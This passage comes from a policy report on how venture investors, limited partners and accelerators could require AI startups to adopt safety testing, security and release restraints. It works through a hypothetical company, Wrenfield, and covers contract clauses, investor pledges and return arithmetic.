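Most of these rights also end if the company does well enough. In 95% of the financings that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the investors' special shares converted automatically into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. The investors then lost their extra votes, board seats and vetoes. A safety requirement that depended on those rights would end just as the company became large and successful.

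### Money in stages

Investors rarely give a company all the money it will need up front. According to *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023), they usually provide enough for 12 to 24 months. When that money runs low, existing investors can decline to provide more, and new investors will ask them why. This may be the strongest power investors have after signing, because they can use it without a lawsuit, a vote or a special clause.

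Some investors also split a single round into instalments and pay the later ones only if the company reaches agreed milestones. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, 15% of financings worked this way, and in two of them investors paid only 5% at the start. Milestones included finishing clinical tests, winning a patent and hiring new executives. Kapen (2025), a lawyer, writes in *Milestone Money* that the practice has since spread from the life sciences to software. The NVCA added standard wording for it to its templates in October 2025.

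Wrenfield's lead investor could use this structure for evaluation. It might pay $10 million of the $15 million at signing and the rest once an outside laboratory had tested whether the software refuses dangerous orders. How well this worked would depend on several choices that Kapen describes. If the investor judged the milestone itself, the founders would worry that it might back out for unrelated reasons, so the new templates suggest certification by the board or a third party. The investor could also ask for tighter reporting between payments and make Wrenfield repeat its warranties at each payment, so that what it warranted in March would also have to be true in September.

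Paying for a test result raises the same problem as the deleted tests. Economists have long argued that when people do several jobs and only one is measured, they neglect the others, and Kaplan and Strömberg discuss this as a reason to rely less on explicit targets. With $5 million at stake and two months of cash left, Wrenfield's engineers would be under great pressure to pass the laboratory's tests, even by training the software on very similar ones. A milestone such as hiring a qualified head of testing is harder to game, though it proves less about the software.

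### Replacing the chief executive

An investor group that controls the board can dismiss the founder. Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri (2002) compared Silicon Valley companies in the Stanford sample that had raised venture capital with others that hadn't. Those with venture capital were more than twice as likely to change their chief executive. They were also more likely to adopt stock option plans and formal personnel policies, and to hire a head of marketing.

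These changes affect roles and routines, which imprinting research suggests are the features most likely to last. If investors can get a startup to hire a head of marketing earlier than it otherwise would, they could presumably do the same for a head of security. However, the study did not measure security hiring, and investors may have picked companies that were about to professionalise anyway.

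Dismissing a founder is also a risky way to protect a safety practice the founder started. In the Stanford data, a founder's blueprint was much less likely to be intact once someone else ran the firm. An investor would have to choose a successor who wanted the practice, but would probably look mainly for someone who could sell.

### A test that used airline routes

It is hard to tell whether investors improve companies or just choose good ones. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) separates the two by studying new airline routes that shortened the trip between an investor and a company it had already invested in. Because the investor chose the company before the route opened, picking better companies can't explain any improvement that followed.

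Their data cover 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006. For 1,131 pairs of investor and company, a new route cut the round trip by an average of about two hours. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The probability of going public rose by 1.0%, and that of either going public or being bought for a good price by 1.4%. A booming city might attract both airlines and inventors, so the researchers compared companies with others in the same city and year, and checked routes that opened only because two airlines had merged. The results held, and the effects were mainly among lead investors, who do most of the supervising.

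In a survey of 306 venture capitalists by the same researchers, almost 90% agreed that they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight. Together, these findings are good evidence that an investor's attention changes what a company does, even when the contract stays the same. The effects are modest, but they come from saving only two hours of travel.

Bernstein and colleagues measured patents and profitable exits, both outcomes investors want. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on accidents, data breaches or withdrawn products. More visits from investors might make a company more careful or lead it to launch sooner.

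### Why investors have less control than they used to

Venture investors have much less control over startups than they did in the early 2000s. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round among startups that first raised venture money in 2003, but about 25% among those that started in 2013. The average share of a company sold in a Series A also fell, from 46% in 2002 to 30% in 2019, according to figures that Broughman and Wansley cite. Some investors publicize their restraint, such as the venture firm Founders Fund, which has explicitly ruled out replacing a founder with an outside chief executive.

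Cheap computing explains part of this. Before 2006, an internet startup had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Amazon then began renting servers by the hour. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares the kinds of startup that gained most from this change, such as online shops and social networks, with kinds that gained little. First funding rounds shrank by 20% for the startups that gained most, relative to the others. Investors nearly doubled the number of new companies they backed each year, without a matching rise in follow-on investments, and became less likely to take a board seat.

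People in the industry call this approach "spray and pray". An investor writes many small cheques, learns quickly which companies are working and abandons the others. This makes financial sense, because a partner who backs 40 companies can't sit on all their boards. Ewens and colleagues note that young and inexperienced founders got money they wouldn't have got before, but less guidance than their predecessors had.

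Using the same comparison, Ewens and Malenko found that cheap computing raised the share of companies whose founders controlled the board after a Series A by about 7 percentage points, from a base of 36%, and lowered the share controlled by investors by about 7 points, from a base of 29%. Bargaining power also mattered more generally. In the quarter of their data where investors were strongest, founders controlled the first-round board 13 points less often than in the middle of the range. This directly supports the idea that an investor's influence depends on how easily the company could find another investor.

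AI may be reducing investors' control over some startups and increasing it over others. A company like Wrenfield, which pays per use for a finished model, can test an idea even more cheaply than a web startup could in 2007, so its first investors may be more distant. A company that trains its own models needs enormous sums before it knows whether the models will work, which ought to give investors more control.

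Famous AI founders seem to have kept control anyway. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in a seed round before it had released a product, and Murati reportedly kept a deciding vote on the board. Discovery Loop's founders probably had similar bargaining power. These founders are among the most sought-after in the world, so their deals are a poor guide to the terms a ten-person company could get. But a missing safeguard could matter most at companies like theirs.

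### What a venture fund needs from its companies

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. One returns a hundred times the money, or $500 million, and the other 19 return nothing. The fund gets back five times what it invested. A partner who spends a month rescuing one of the failures and recovers the full investment gains the fund $5 million, but would gain it $10 million by using that month to make the successful company worth 2% more.

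Broughman and Wansley build on this arithmetic to argue that investors use their position to persuade founders to take bigger risks. An investor with 20 companies can afford to lose most of them, while a founder has only one and would often prefer a safer path to a moderate success. As the venture capitalist Josh Kopelman put it, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." Their theory differs from the older view, which they call the monitor model, that investors sit on boards to stop founders from being lazy or wasting money.

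Founders and venture investors therefore strike an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues very fast growth, and in return the investor lets the founder sell some shares early and stay in charge when the company struggles, and softens the consequences for them if it fails. Broughman and Wansley say this encourages strategies such as hiring without proper checks, releasing unfinished products, and selling something illegal in the hope that its popularity will change the law. People outside the bargain bear part of the risk without compensation.

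The usual investment contract makes founders more willing to take risks. Venture investors normally hold preferred stock, which lets them take their money back before founders and staff get anything. After its Series A, Wrenfield has raised $18.2 million. If it sold for $20 million, and all its investors had this right, they would take $18.2 million and leave $1.8 million for the founders and staff. If it sold for $200 million, the investors would do better by converting to ordinary shares and taking their 36%, leaving the founders and staff $128 million, about 70 times as much for a price ten times higher.

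The same right makes investors more cautious than founders when a company is worth roughly what the investors put in, because they can recover nearly all their money by selling. Investors are most likely to push for risk while a huge success still looks possible, which is also when a young AI company is deciding how quickly to release its product.

Broughman and Wansley offer a model and examples, such as Uber, WeWork and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but they do not measure how often investors push founders towards danger. Competition between investors could explain much of the same behaviour, since a firm that wants to win deals has to be pleasant to founders. They doubt that competition explains all of it, because founders would also gain from good supervision at the right price. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because a merely passive investor might accept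 a standard safety clause that took no effort to include, while one who wants the company to move faster would resist any clause that slowed it down.

### A launch delay in numbers

Suppose Wrenfield is ready to launch a version that orders hazardous materials without a person's approval, and its engineers want six more months of testing. If it launches now, its investors have a 5% chance of a hundredfold return. Waiting would give competitors time to catch up and cut that chance to 4%. Launching now also carries a probability p of an accident that destroys the company, which the testing would prevent. In every other case the shares end up worthless. As a multiple of the money invested, the expected returns are:

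Launch now: (1 − p) × 5% × 100 = 5 − 5p

Wait: 4% × 100 = 4

Waiting is better for the investors only if 5p is greater than 1, so p, the risk of an accident, has to exceed 20%. They can tolerate such a high risk because in 19 cases out of 20 the company would fail anyway, and their shares would be worthless with or without an accident.

The size of the return doesn't affect this threshold. If it were tenfold instead of hundredfold, the expected returns would be 0.5 − 0.5p from launching and 0.4 from waiting, so p would still have to exceed 20%. Skewed returns matter when caution makes a moderate success more likely. Suppose waiting also raised the chance of a threefold return from 20% to 40%. Without any accident risk, the investors would expect 5.6 times their money from launching and 5.2 times from waiting, so they would still launch. The founders might well prefer to wait, because waiting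 would cut their chance of getting nothing from 75% to 56%.

The sum leaves out everyone who doesn't own shares. If p is 10% in the original example, the Series A investors' $15 million stake is worth $67.5 million to them if the company launches and $60 million if it waits. They own a fifth of the company, so launching is worth $37.5 million more than waiting to all the shareholders together. If the accident would do $1 billion of damage to other people, its expected cost to them is 10% of that, or $100 million. Unless customers gain a great deal from having the product six months earlier, launching is a bad decision overall, even though it is good for every owner of the company.

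The same reasoning favours practices that cost very little. Roughly, a safety measure pays for investors if it lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by more percentage points than the percentage of expected return it costs. If hardware login keys cost Wrenfield 0.01% of its expected value, they would only have to prevent a break-in that would ruin the company one time in 10,000. A good test file costs more, but would still pay if it prevented a ruinous failure one time in a few hundred. Investors therefore have sound financial reasons to ask for both. A six-month delay, by contrast, would have to prevent a disaster one time in five to be worth its cost.

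### Costs that could change investors' minds

Investors do bear some costs that this example leaves out, such as liability. Adding liability wouldn't change the example, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and the accident has already made their shares worthless. Liability matters for accidents that a company could otherwise survive. If an accident would cost Wrenfield half its value, the investors would prefer to wait only if p exceeded 40%. If lawsuits raised the loss to the whole value, the threshold would fall to 20%, and further liability for the company couldn't lower it any more.

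A venture firm can lose more than its investment if an accident damages its reputation, because it has other companies and will want to raise another fund. If a notorious accident cost the investors a further five times what they had put into Wrenfield, the threshold would fall from 20% to 10%. It isn't clear that accidents cost investors nearly that much. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors are most careful to maintain a reputation for being kind to founders, and almost never sue or publicly criticise them. A firm known for delaying launches might lose more deals than one known for backing a company that hurt somebody.

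Later buyers of the company could have the largest effect. In the example, waiting costs investors a fifth of their expected return. If an acquirer or stock market investors would pay a fifth less for a company that had launched without proper tests, its investors would gain nothing from launching early, even if there were no chance of an accident. This works only if the buyer looks closely and cares about what it finds. Google's deal with Character.AI shows that even a sophisticated buyer may pay well for a product with few protections for children.

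The remaining possibility is that limited partners would object. A large pension fund owns a small piece of nearly every listed company, so it bears some of the harm that a startup does to others. Suppose it supplies 5% of the venture fund that made the whole Series A investment, and owns 0.1% of the stock market. With p at 10%, launching early is worth $7.5 million to the venture fund. The pension fund's share is $375,000, or $300,000 after the venture firm takes a typical 20% of the profit. An accident that cut the value of other listed companies by $1 billion would cost the pension fund $1 million. A 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $100,000, so the pension fund would still prefer an early launch. The damage to listed companies would have to exceed $3 billion before it preferred to wait, and harm to people's health might barely affect the value of its portfolio.

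So pension funds and endowments have a financial reason to restrain startups that could cause very large disasters, but little reason to worry about smaller disasters. They don't vote on what a startup does, and their best chance to ask for safety conditions comes every few years, when a venture firm raises its next fund. But a firm that has just had an investment return a hundredfold can choose among LPs, much as a promising founder can choose among investors.

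## Safety terms that investors have tried in AI deals

Cheap safeguards such as login keys and a test file make financial sense for investors, and the usual contracts can include them. But so far, investors' public efforts on AI safety have mostly been pledges and lists of questions. Standard contracts now mention AI, but the AI terms in the American one mainly protect a company's ownership of its software.

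### Pledges to make an effort

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit group of technology investors and executives, released the best-known pledge in November 2023. Its five commitments are to get the whole organisation behind responsible AI, be open about how the company builds and uses AI, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products for safety, and keep improving. Thirty-five investors signed at the launch, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital and Lux Capital. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later put the number of signatories at over 100.

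RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, told Axios (2023) that large companies' methods weren't practical for early-stage startups and that building in responsibility at the start was more efficient. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux, said his firm signed because it wanted people to adopt AI widely, which he thought they would do only if they felt comfortable with it.

According to Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), the investors promised only to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments during due diligence, and to foster responsible practices. An investor could arguably meet these terms by sending Wrenfield's founders a link to the commitments and asking about them at the next meeting.

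Some early descriptions made the pledge sound stronger. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* called the planned protocol an "accountability mechanism", and Fortune (2023) reported in October that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. RIL may have weakened the terms before the launch, or Fortune may have overstated them. A week before Fortune's report, Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) described a draft that asked venture firms only to consider the commitments and encourage their companies to do the same.

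Critics attacked the pledge from opposite directions. A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished by Government Technology, pointed out that it had no clear enforcement mechanism. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement with the comment "Absolutely not." *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, complained of vague definitions and too little optimism about technology, and relayed a joke that the signatories were a handy list of investors to avoid. If founders took the joke seriously, signing even this mild pledge could lose a venture firm deals.

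There is little evidence of what signatories did next. Amnesty reviewed the websites of two accelerators and ten of the largest venture firms investing in generative AI, and scored their human rights practices out of 16. Nine of the 12 scored zero. General Catalyst and Insight Partners, which had both signed RIL's pledge, scored 6 and 8, partly for procedures they were still setting up. None of the 12 replied to Amnesty's letters. But Amnesty published its review within weeks of the launch, and a firm that tested its companies' products without saying so online would still have scored zero. No signatory seems to have publicly reported turning down a deal, or getting a company to delay a release, because of the pledge.

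A smaller group, mostly investors in cybersecurity and defence, made more specific promises. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* has 21 signatories and 14 commitments. The signatories say they will ensure that their companies test AI models robustly, protect them against misuse, look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" and defend themselves against cyberattacks, including state-backed ones. These promises cover evaluation and security fairly well. They also restrict deployment somewhat, by barring companies from selling to countries that break international law as the United States recognises it. However, none of the 14 commitments calls for a company to hold back a product that fails its tests.

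Paladin's principles apply to new investments that a signatory leads, which is when an investor has the most bargaining power. The principles also allow investors to write the commitments into contracts or follow up on them through the board. But each company chooses its own methods, and the signatories promise only their best efforts "if at all possible". Many of the companies they invest in probably sell to governments and large businesses that would ask about security anyway.

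### Questions before investing

Some investors have published the questions they ask, or think others should ask, during due diligence. Radical Ventures, one of Discovery Loop's seed investors, released a framework based on what it uses internally to assess the risks of AI startups. In December 2025, the investor networks Reframe Venture and ImpactVC released a toolkit with the nonprofit Project Liberty Institute.

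The toolkit's questions vary with a startup's sector and stage. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), they help investors find a company's strengths and blind spots, and see how its data and suppliers affect its resilience and users' trust. An investor might ask Wrenfield who owns the laboratory records its software uses, or what would happen if its model provider closed its account. These are good questions, but the investor would still have to think to ask about toxins.

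The toolkit is for investors' own use, and Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) stresses that it is "not a form to send directly to founders". This avoids the boilerplate answers a form would invite, but it also makes the result depend on how much the investor knows about AI.

Between September 2025 and February 2026, the toolkit's makers surveyed 56 venture investors in North America, Europe and elsewhere. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27% said they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, though 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues in general. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*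 (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence.

The organisers had hoped for 100 replies but got 56, so the 14% amounts to about eight people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. But the organisers distributed the survey through their own networks, whose members are more likely than most investors to care about the subject.

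The survey's three sponsors also have an interest in the result. Reframe Venture offers training in responsible AI as well as the toolkit, and all three want investors to put money into this area. This is a reason to be cautious about the 73%, which in any case measures what investors believe, not what their companies earned. The low self-ratings also suit an organisation that offers training, but the sponsors' bias probably matters less for that finding because investors had little reason to understate their own ability in an anonymous survey.

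UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, is a more ordinary checklist that shows what many investors want to find out first. It suggests three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the founders can give a live demonstration using the investor's own inputs, what their gross margin on AI revenue is, and what their three biggest customers use the product for every day. None is about safety, but an investor in Wrenfield could use the live demonstration to ask for the ingredients of a toxin. This would take two minutes, and the founders couldn't prepare for it by deleting tests.

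### AI clauses in the standard contracts

Two trade bodies, the American NVCA and the British Private Equity & Venture Capital Association (BVCA), now called UK Private Capital, have added AI warranties to their model contracts. The BVCA did so in February 2025. The comparison below follows *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) by Orrick, a law firm that helped to shape the British text.

| Subject | US model contract (NVCA) | UK model contract (BVCA) |
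|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Generative AI tools | All AI and machine learning |
| Training data | General warranties only | Lawful collection and a record of sources |
| Harm and accuracy | No specific AI warranty | AI systems don't pose a risk, cause harm, or give inaccurate or biased results |
| Documents and governance | No specific AI warranty | Policies on ethical use, and explanations a regulator could follow |
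| Ownership of software | Use of AI hasn't damaged the company's rights | General warranties only |

The American clause is mainly about a startup's own use of tools such as chatbots and coding assistants. As Day Pitney (2024) summarises it, the company warrants that it follows the tools' licences and the law, doesn't enter confidential information into a tool that will train on it, and hasn't used the tools to develop important software in a way that weakens its ownership. Wrenfield could truthfully sign all of this even if its software would order toxin ingredients for anyone who asked.

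Wrenfield could hardly sign the British warranty without adding exceptions, because software that buys chemicals poses some risk and any system built on a language model is sometimes inaccurate. It would have to disclose these problems to its investors in writing, which may be the most useful effect of such a broad warranty.

Disclosure is the main purpose of the American warranties too. NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024) explains in its notes that a company must list any exceptions in a schedule, and that preparing the schedule drives due diligence. Venture investors don't expect to sue over founders' good-faith statements that turn out to be wrong.

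A safety warranty could work the same way. Suppose Wrenfield had to warrant that, to its knowledge, its software refuses orders for listed hazardous materials. The template defines a company's knowledge as what its senior people know "after reasonable investigation", so the founders couldn't safely sign without checking. If 20 of the 200 test requests had failed, they would have to list the failures, and the investor could negotiate over each one.

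Some signed contracts already contain similar language. Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* includes a company's statement that its AI has been regularly tested "for accuracy and reliability". The wording suggests that the clause comes from the sale of a whole company, where buyers usually demand more than venture investors do. The clause doesn't cover dangerous uses, but a lawyer could add those in a few words.

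Investors usually add new terms when a violation of the law could put them in legal trouble. For example, the October 2025 changes to the NVCA documents require both companies and investors to state that they are free of certain links to countries such as China and Russia. According to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), these warranties follow new federal rules on foreign investment and bulk data, which took effect in January and April 2025. Hardly any law requires a small AI company to test for dangerous abilities, so investors have had no similar reason to add a safety clause.

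Promises about future conduct are rarer than warranties. The closest precedent is an optional cybersecurity covenant in recent editions of the NVCA's model investors' rights agreement. Within an agreed number of days after the deal closes, the company must limit access to confidential data to those who need it and put reasonable safeguards in place. It must also review the safeguards regularly and train its staff. The British association's summary of its 2025 changes mentions new undertakings on bribery, money laundering, tax evasion and sanctions, but none on AI.

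Startups also encounter these contracts fairly late. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments* says that its templates are for a Series A and aren't suitable for seed rounds. A startup that raises its seed money on SAFEs, as Wrenfield did, would probably have a product and paying customers before it saw any of these clauses.

### What a safety covenant would say

A safety covenant would be the strongest of these instruments. The terms below are invented, but all would fit in an ordinary Series A contract.

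| Practice | What Wrenfield would promise | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Run the agreed tests before every update, and pay for an outside test each quarter | A laboratory that the investor and the founders both accept |
| Security | Require hardware keys for all staff, and report any break-in to the board within three days | A security firm, once a year |
| Deployment restraint | Keep a person's approval on orders for listed materials until an outside test shows that the software refuses dangerous ones | The same laboratory, reporting to the whole board |

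The wording of the release promise matters most. A promise that "Wrenfield will release its software responsibly" would be almost impossible to enforce. A promise to keep one named feature switched off until a named laboratory has tested it is much clearer, and leaves the company free to release everything else. Someone would have to update the list of materials, though, and the founders would want a deadline for the laboratory so that a slow test couldn't delay a product indefinitely.

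Deciding what a breach should cost is harder. If Wrenfield skipped its tests for a month and nothing went wrong, its investors would struggle to prove any financial loss, so a court might award them almost nothing. A contract could instead set a fixed payment, such as $1 million. Since the founders own 56% of the company after the Series A, they would indirectly bear $560,000 of it. That would give them a strong reason to comply, but the money would come out of the budget for engineers and testing.

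The investor could also hold back part of its investment. But if Wrenfield had two months of cash left, withholding $5 million over a few missed tests could destroy the company and wipe out the $10 million the investor had already put in. The founders would know this and might not believe the threat. Foley & Lardner also warn that paying in instalments leads to more disputes. If the investor wrongly refused to pay, the NVCA's optional wording would convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones.

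A smaller, automatic consequence would probably work better. If Wrenfield missed a test, automatic ordering of listed materials could stop until it had run it, and the investor could send in a laboratory at Wrenfield's expense. Nobody would have to sue or prove a loss, and the penalty would reduce the danger the test was meant to catch.

Investors could still waive a well-written covenant later, unless a third party had to agree to any change. California has that kind of role in its agreement with OpenAI. Wrenfield's contract could give the role to a nonprofit, but few founders would want an outsider who had invested nothing to have a say over their product.

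### Funders who wanted a say

A few early funders of AI companies cared more about safety than profit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grantmaker said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the extra money. Open Philanthropy isn't publicly known to have asked for particular tests or limits on release.

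The grant soon became a small part of OpenAI's funding. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 33 times as much. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Several of OpenAI's investors then pushed for his return, as Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) recounts. One of them, Vinod Khosla, said his firm wanted Altman back but would support him "in whatever he does next".

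For $30 million, Open Philanthropy got a board seat whose holder could help dismiss the chief executive, which is more power than any investor pledge provides. But the seat gave its holder no way to make the dismissal last once the staff and the larger funders opposed it.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, tried to influence AI companies as a shareholder. He invested early in DeepMind and served on its board, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. If he obtained specific promises about testing or release from either company, they aren't public. Any influence he had as a shareholder and director of DeepMind ended when Google bought the company.

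Tallinn later sounded doubtful about the approach. In 2023 he praised Anthropic for paying more attention to safety than its competitors, but said he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. After OpenAI's board crisis that November, he told Semafor that voluntary governance schemes had proved fragile and that the world shouldn't rely on them. His doubts carry weight because he had spent a decade trying to influence AI companies from the inside and stood to profit from Anthropic's success.

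Open Philanthropy and Tallinn chose companies whose founders already worried about AI, so it is hard to know what the investments changed, and neither case shows what a safety-minded investor could get from an ordinary startup. The investments may also have helped the companies build more powerful models sooner.

### The case against safety terms

Andreessen is probably the most prominent opponent of such terms. In a 2023 manifesto, which Amnesty quotes, he listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) covers a 7,000-word essay he wrote earlier that year against people who fear AI. The essay compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, which was supported by both sincere reformers and bootleggers who wanted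 to get rich from it. He argues that the bootleggers in AI are large companies that would gain from rules that new competitors can't afford.

The argument is about government regulation, but part of it also applies to investors' terms. Suppose an outside laboratory charges $30,000 for each quarterly test, or $120,000 a year. That is 4% of Wrenfield's $3 million seed round, and perhaps the cost of an engineer. Once Wrenfield has $20 million in revenue, the same tests would cost 0.6% of that revenue, and for a company the size of Google the expense would be negligible. If every seed investor required such tests, some small companies would grow more slowly and a few might never start.

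Investors can deal with much of this objection more easily than a legislature can. They can ask for login keys at the seed round and outside tests only after the Series A, pay for the tests, or exempt a company whose product can't do much harm. The complaint that nobody has shown that the tests prevent accidents is harder to answer. An investor who demands a poor test burdens the startup and may give everyone involved false confidence.

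The political mood in October 2026 favoured the opponents. ABC News reported that investors at San Francisco's Tech Week cheered light regulation, and that panellists discussed the $13.5 billion the US government had set aside for autonomous systems and AI in defence. It also reported that Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises President Trump on science and technology, organised many of the events. The crowd was therefore probably more hostile to safety rules than investors as a whole. Still, a founder who disliked a safety covenant could have found plenty of other investors there.

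### Pressure from limited partners

Limited partners (LPs) could make it harder for founders to avoid safety terms by switching investors. A pension fund that invests through 30 venture firms, each backing 20 AI companies, could reach 600 startups by negotiating 30 agreements. Each agreement could be a side letter (a separate contract between an LP and a venture firm) requiring, for example, that the firm include a security covenant whenever it leads a Series A.

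*Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a survey of American and European LPs in which 75% thought that ignoring the harms of data and AI was a significant long-term investment risk. 88% wanted questions about AI to put to venture firms, but only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop their own approach. Project Liberty Institute and the network now called Reframe Venture ran the survey, so it has much the same problems as their later survey of venture firms.

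Some limited partners (LPs) have started to act. About half of the 56 venture investors expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. ImpactAlpha reports that American LPs were asking direct questions about AI risk while avoiding the politically awkward ESG label. Reframe Venture says that some large LPs already require reports on AI. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* names the European Investment Fund and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among those that voiced concern around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Publicly owned investors like these may care more than a pension fund about harms that don't affect their portfolios.

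So far, the questions are undemanding. Reframe Venture suggests that LPs begin by asking a venture firm how it thinks about responsible AI, which any competent partner could answer without changing anything the firm does. LPs would learn more by asking how many of the firm's AI companies had an outside safety test in the past year, and what happened to those that failed. UK Private Capital reported that discussion at SuperReturn Venture, a large European conference for LPs and venture firms, shifted in June 2026 from responsible investing to returns and national resilience.

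LPs also worry about losing access to the best funds. Pandian and Dunbar, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, heard that some were afraid to press venture firms even on commercial matters, in case the firms shut them out. Reframe Venture argues that LPs have more power than they think, because many venture firms have recently found it hard to raise money. But the firms that most need an LP's money probably don't lead rounds in the most sought-after AI companies.

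## What incubators and accelerators can teach and require

Startups agree to most of the contract terms that could include a safety promise when they raise a Series A. An accelerator may meet a startup almost two years earlier, before the startup has staff or large customers. Accelerators also see many companies. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) cites figures showing that a third of the American startups that raised a Series A in 2015 had been through one.

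Traditional incubators, by contrast, mainly offer cheap office space and shared services such as accounting, and their tenants arrive and leave at different times. Incubators can set rules for their buildings, which matters most when a building contains a shared biology laboratory, but they usually have no fixed course to which they could add lessons on testing.

### From application to demo day

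In the summer of 2005, Y Combinator ran a programme for eight startups. Founders had dinner once a week with an invited expert, and the programme ended with a demo day, when the founders gave short presentations to investors. Hundreds of programmes have copied this format, and most last about three months.

The leading programmes in Hallen and colleagues' study received 1,000 to 2,000 applications for each cohort. They selected companies using written answers, often a video, and interviews of 10 to 30 minutes, which left no time for serious checks on a company's security. They could still have asked one question, such as how a customer could do the most harm with the product. Wrenfield's founders might say that someone could order a toxin's ingredients in several separate purchases. The accelerator would also want to know if they had never thought about it.

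An accelerator's bargaining power is probably greatest at admission. In the four cohorts for which Hallen and colleagues had confidential records, about 1.5% of applicants were accepted. Of the 217 startups that narrowly missed a place, only 32 later joined another accelerator. A leading programme could therefore probably add a condition that is easy to meet without losing many companies, although a team good enough to get in has more alternatives than one that just missed.

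Y Combinator invests $500,000 in every company it accepts, according to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*. Of this, $125,000 buys 7% of the company. The other $375,000 goes into a second SAFE, which later takes the best terms the company gives any other SAFE investor. If those investors' SAFEs value the company at $15 million, the $375,000 becomes another 2.5% (0.375 ÷ 15), for a total of 9.5% before later rounds dilute it. Y Combinator commits the money on the day it accepts a company and attaches no milestones.

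Founders who disliked an extra condition could expect a similar price elsewhere. The median stake that startups sold for $500,000 in 2025 was 7%, according to *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms* (Walker, 2025).

An accelerator could also pay startups in two parts. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gives each startup about $40,000 without taking shares, half at the start and half three months later if the startup still exists (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017, *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*). The second payment could just as easily depend on whether the founders had set up login keys.

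Founders could learn to write a threat list or a test file during the weeks of teaching and mentoring. Hallen and colleagues concluded from 70 interviews at eight of the original American accelerators that the programmes worked mainly by having founders consult many people in a short time, including mentors, customers and other founders. An accelerator could add a security engineer and a professional tester of AI models to its mentors at little cost.

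Demo day then provides a deadline. It also gives the accelerator something to withhold, since many founders join largely to meet investors.

### What an accelerator can enforce afterwards

An accelerator that invested through SAFEs has almost no formal control once the programme ends, because SAFEs usually carry no vote or board seat. In Y Combinator's *Postmoney Safe with Valuation Cap*, the standard template, both sides agree that they have changed only the blanks and bracketed terms, so a safety promise would have to go in a separate document.

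Y Combinator already puts some terms in documents separate from the SAFE. Its *SAFE User Guide* describes a standard side letter that lets an investor buy more shares when the SAFE converts, and every company in the programme signs an agreement containing guidelines specific to Y Combinator. Y Combinator could add a paragraph on testing to that agreement without changing the SAFE. Suing to enforce it would be as unattractive for Y Combinator as for any other shareholder.

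Y Combinator tells founders in its *Founder Ethics* to make sure that their company "resolves privacy and security issues promptly and appropriately". If it decides that a founder has behaved unethically, during the programme or at any time afterwards, it revokes their founder status and their access to its events, software and mailing lists. It can do this without a vote or a court, and the threat lasts longer than most investors' influence. But the rule on privacy and security concerns problems that have already appeared. It doesn't require founders to look for problems before a release, or to hold a release back.

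The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator quietly removed Delve, a compliance startup, from its directory after posts about accusations that it had produced fake reports drew millions of views. Delve denies producing fake reports. It isn't clear whether Y Combinator applied its ethics rules, but it seems to have reacted to outside checks, since the accusations came from a former client.

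### What research says programmes change

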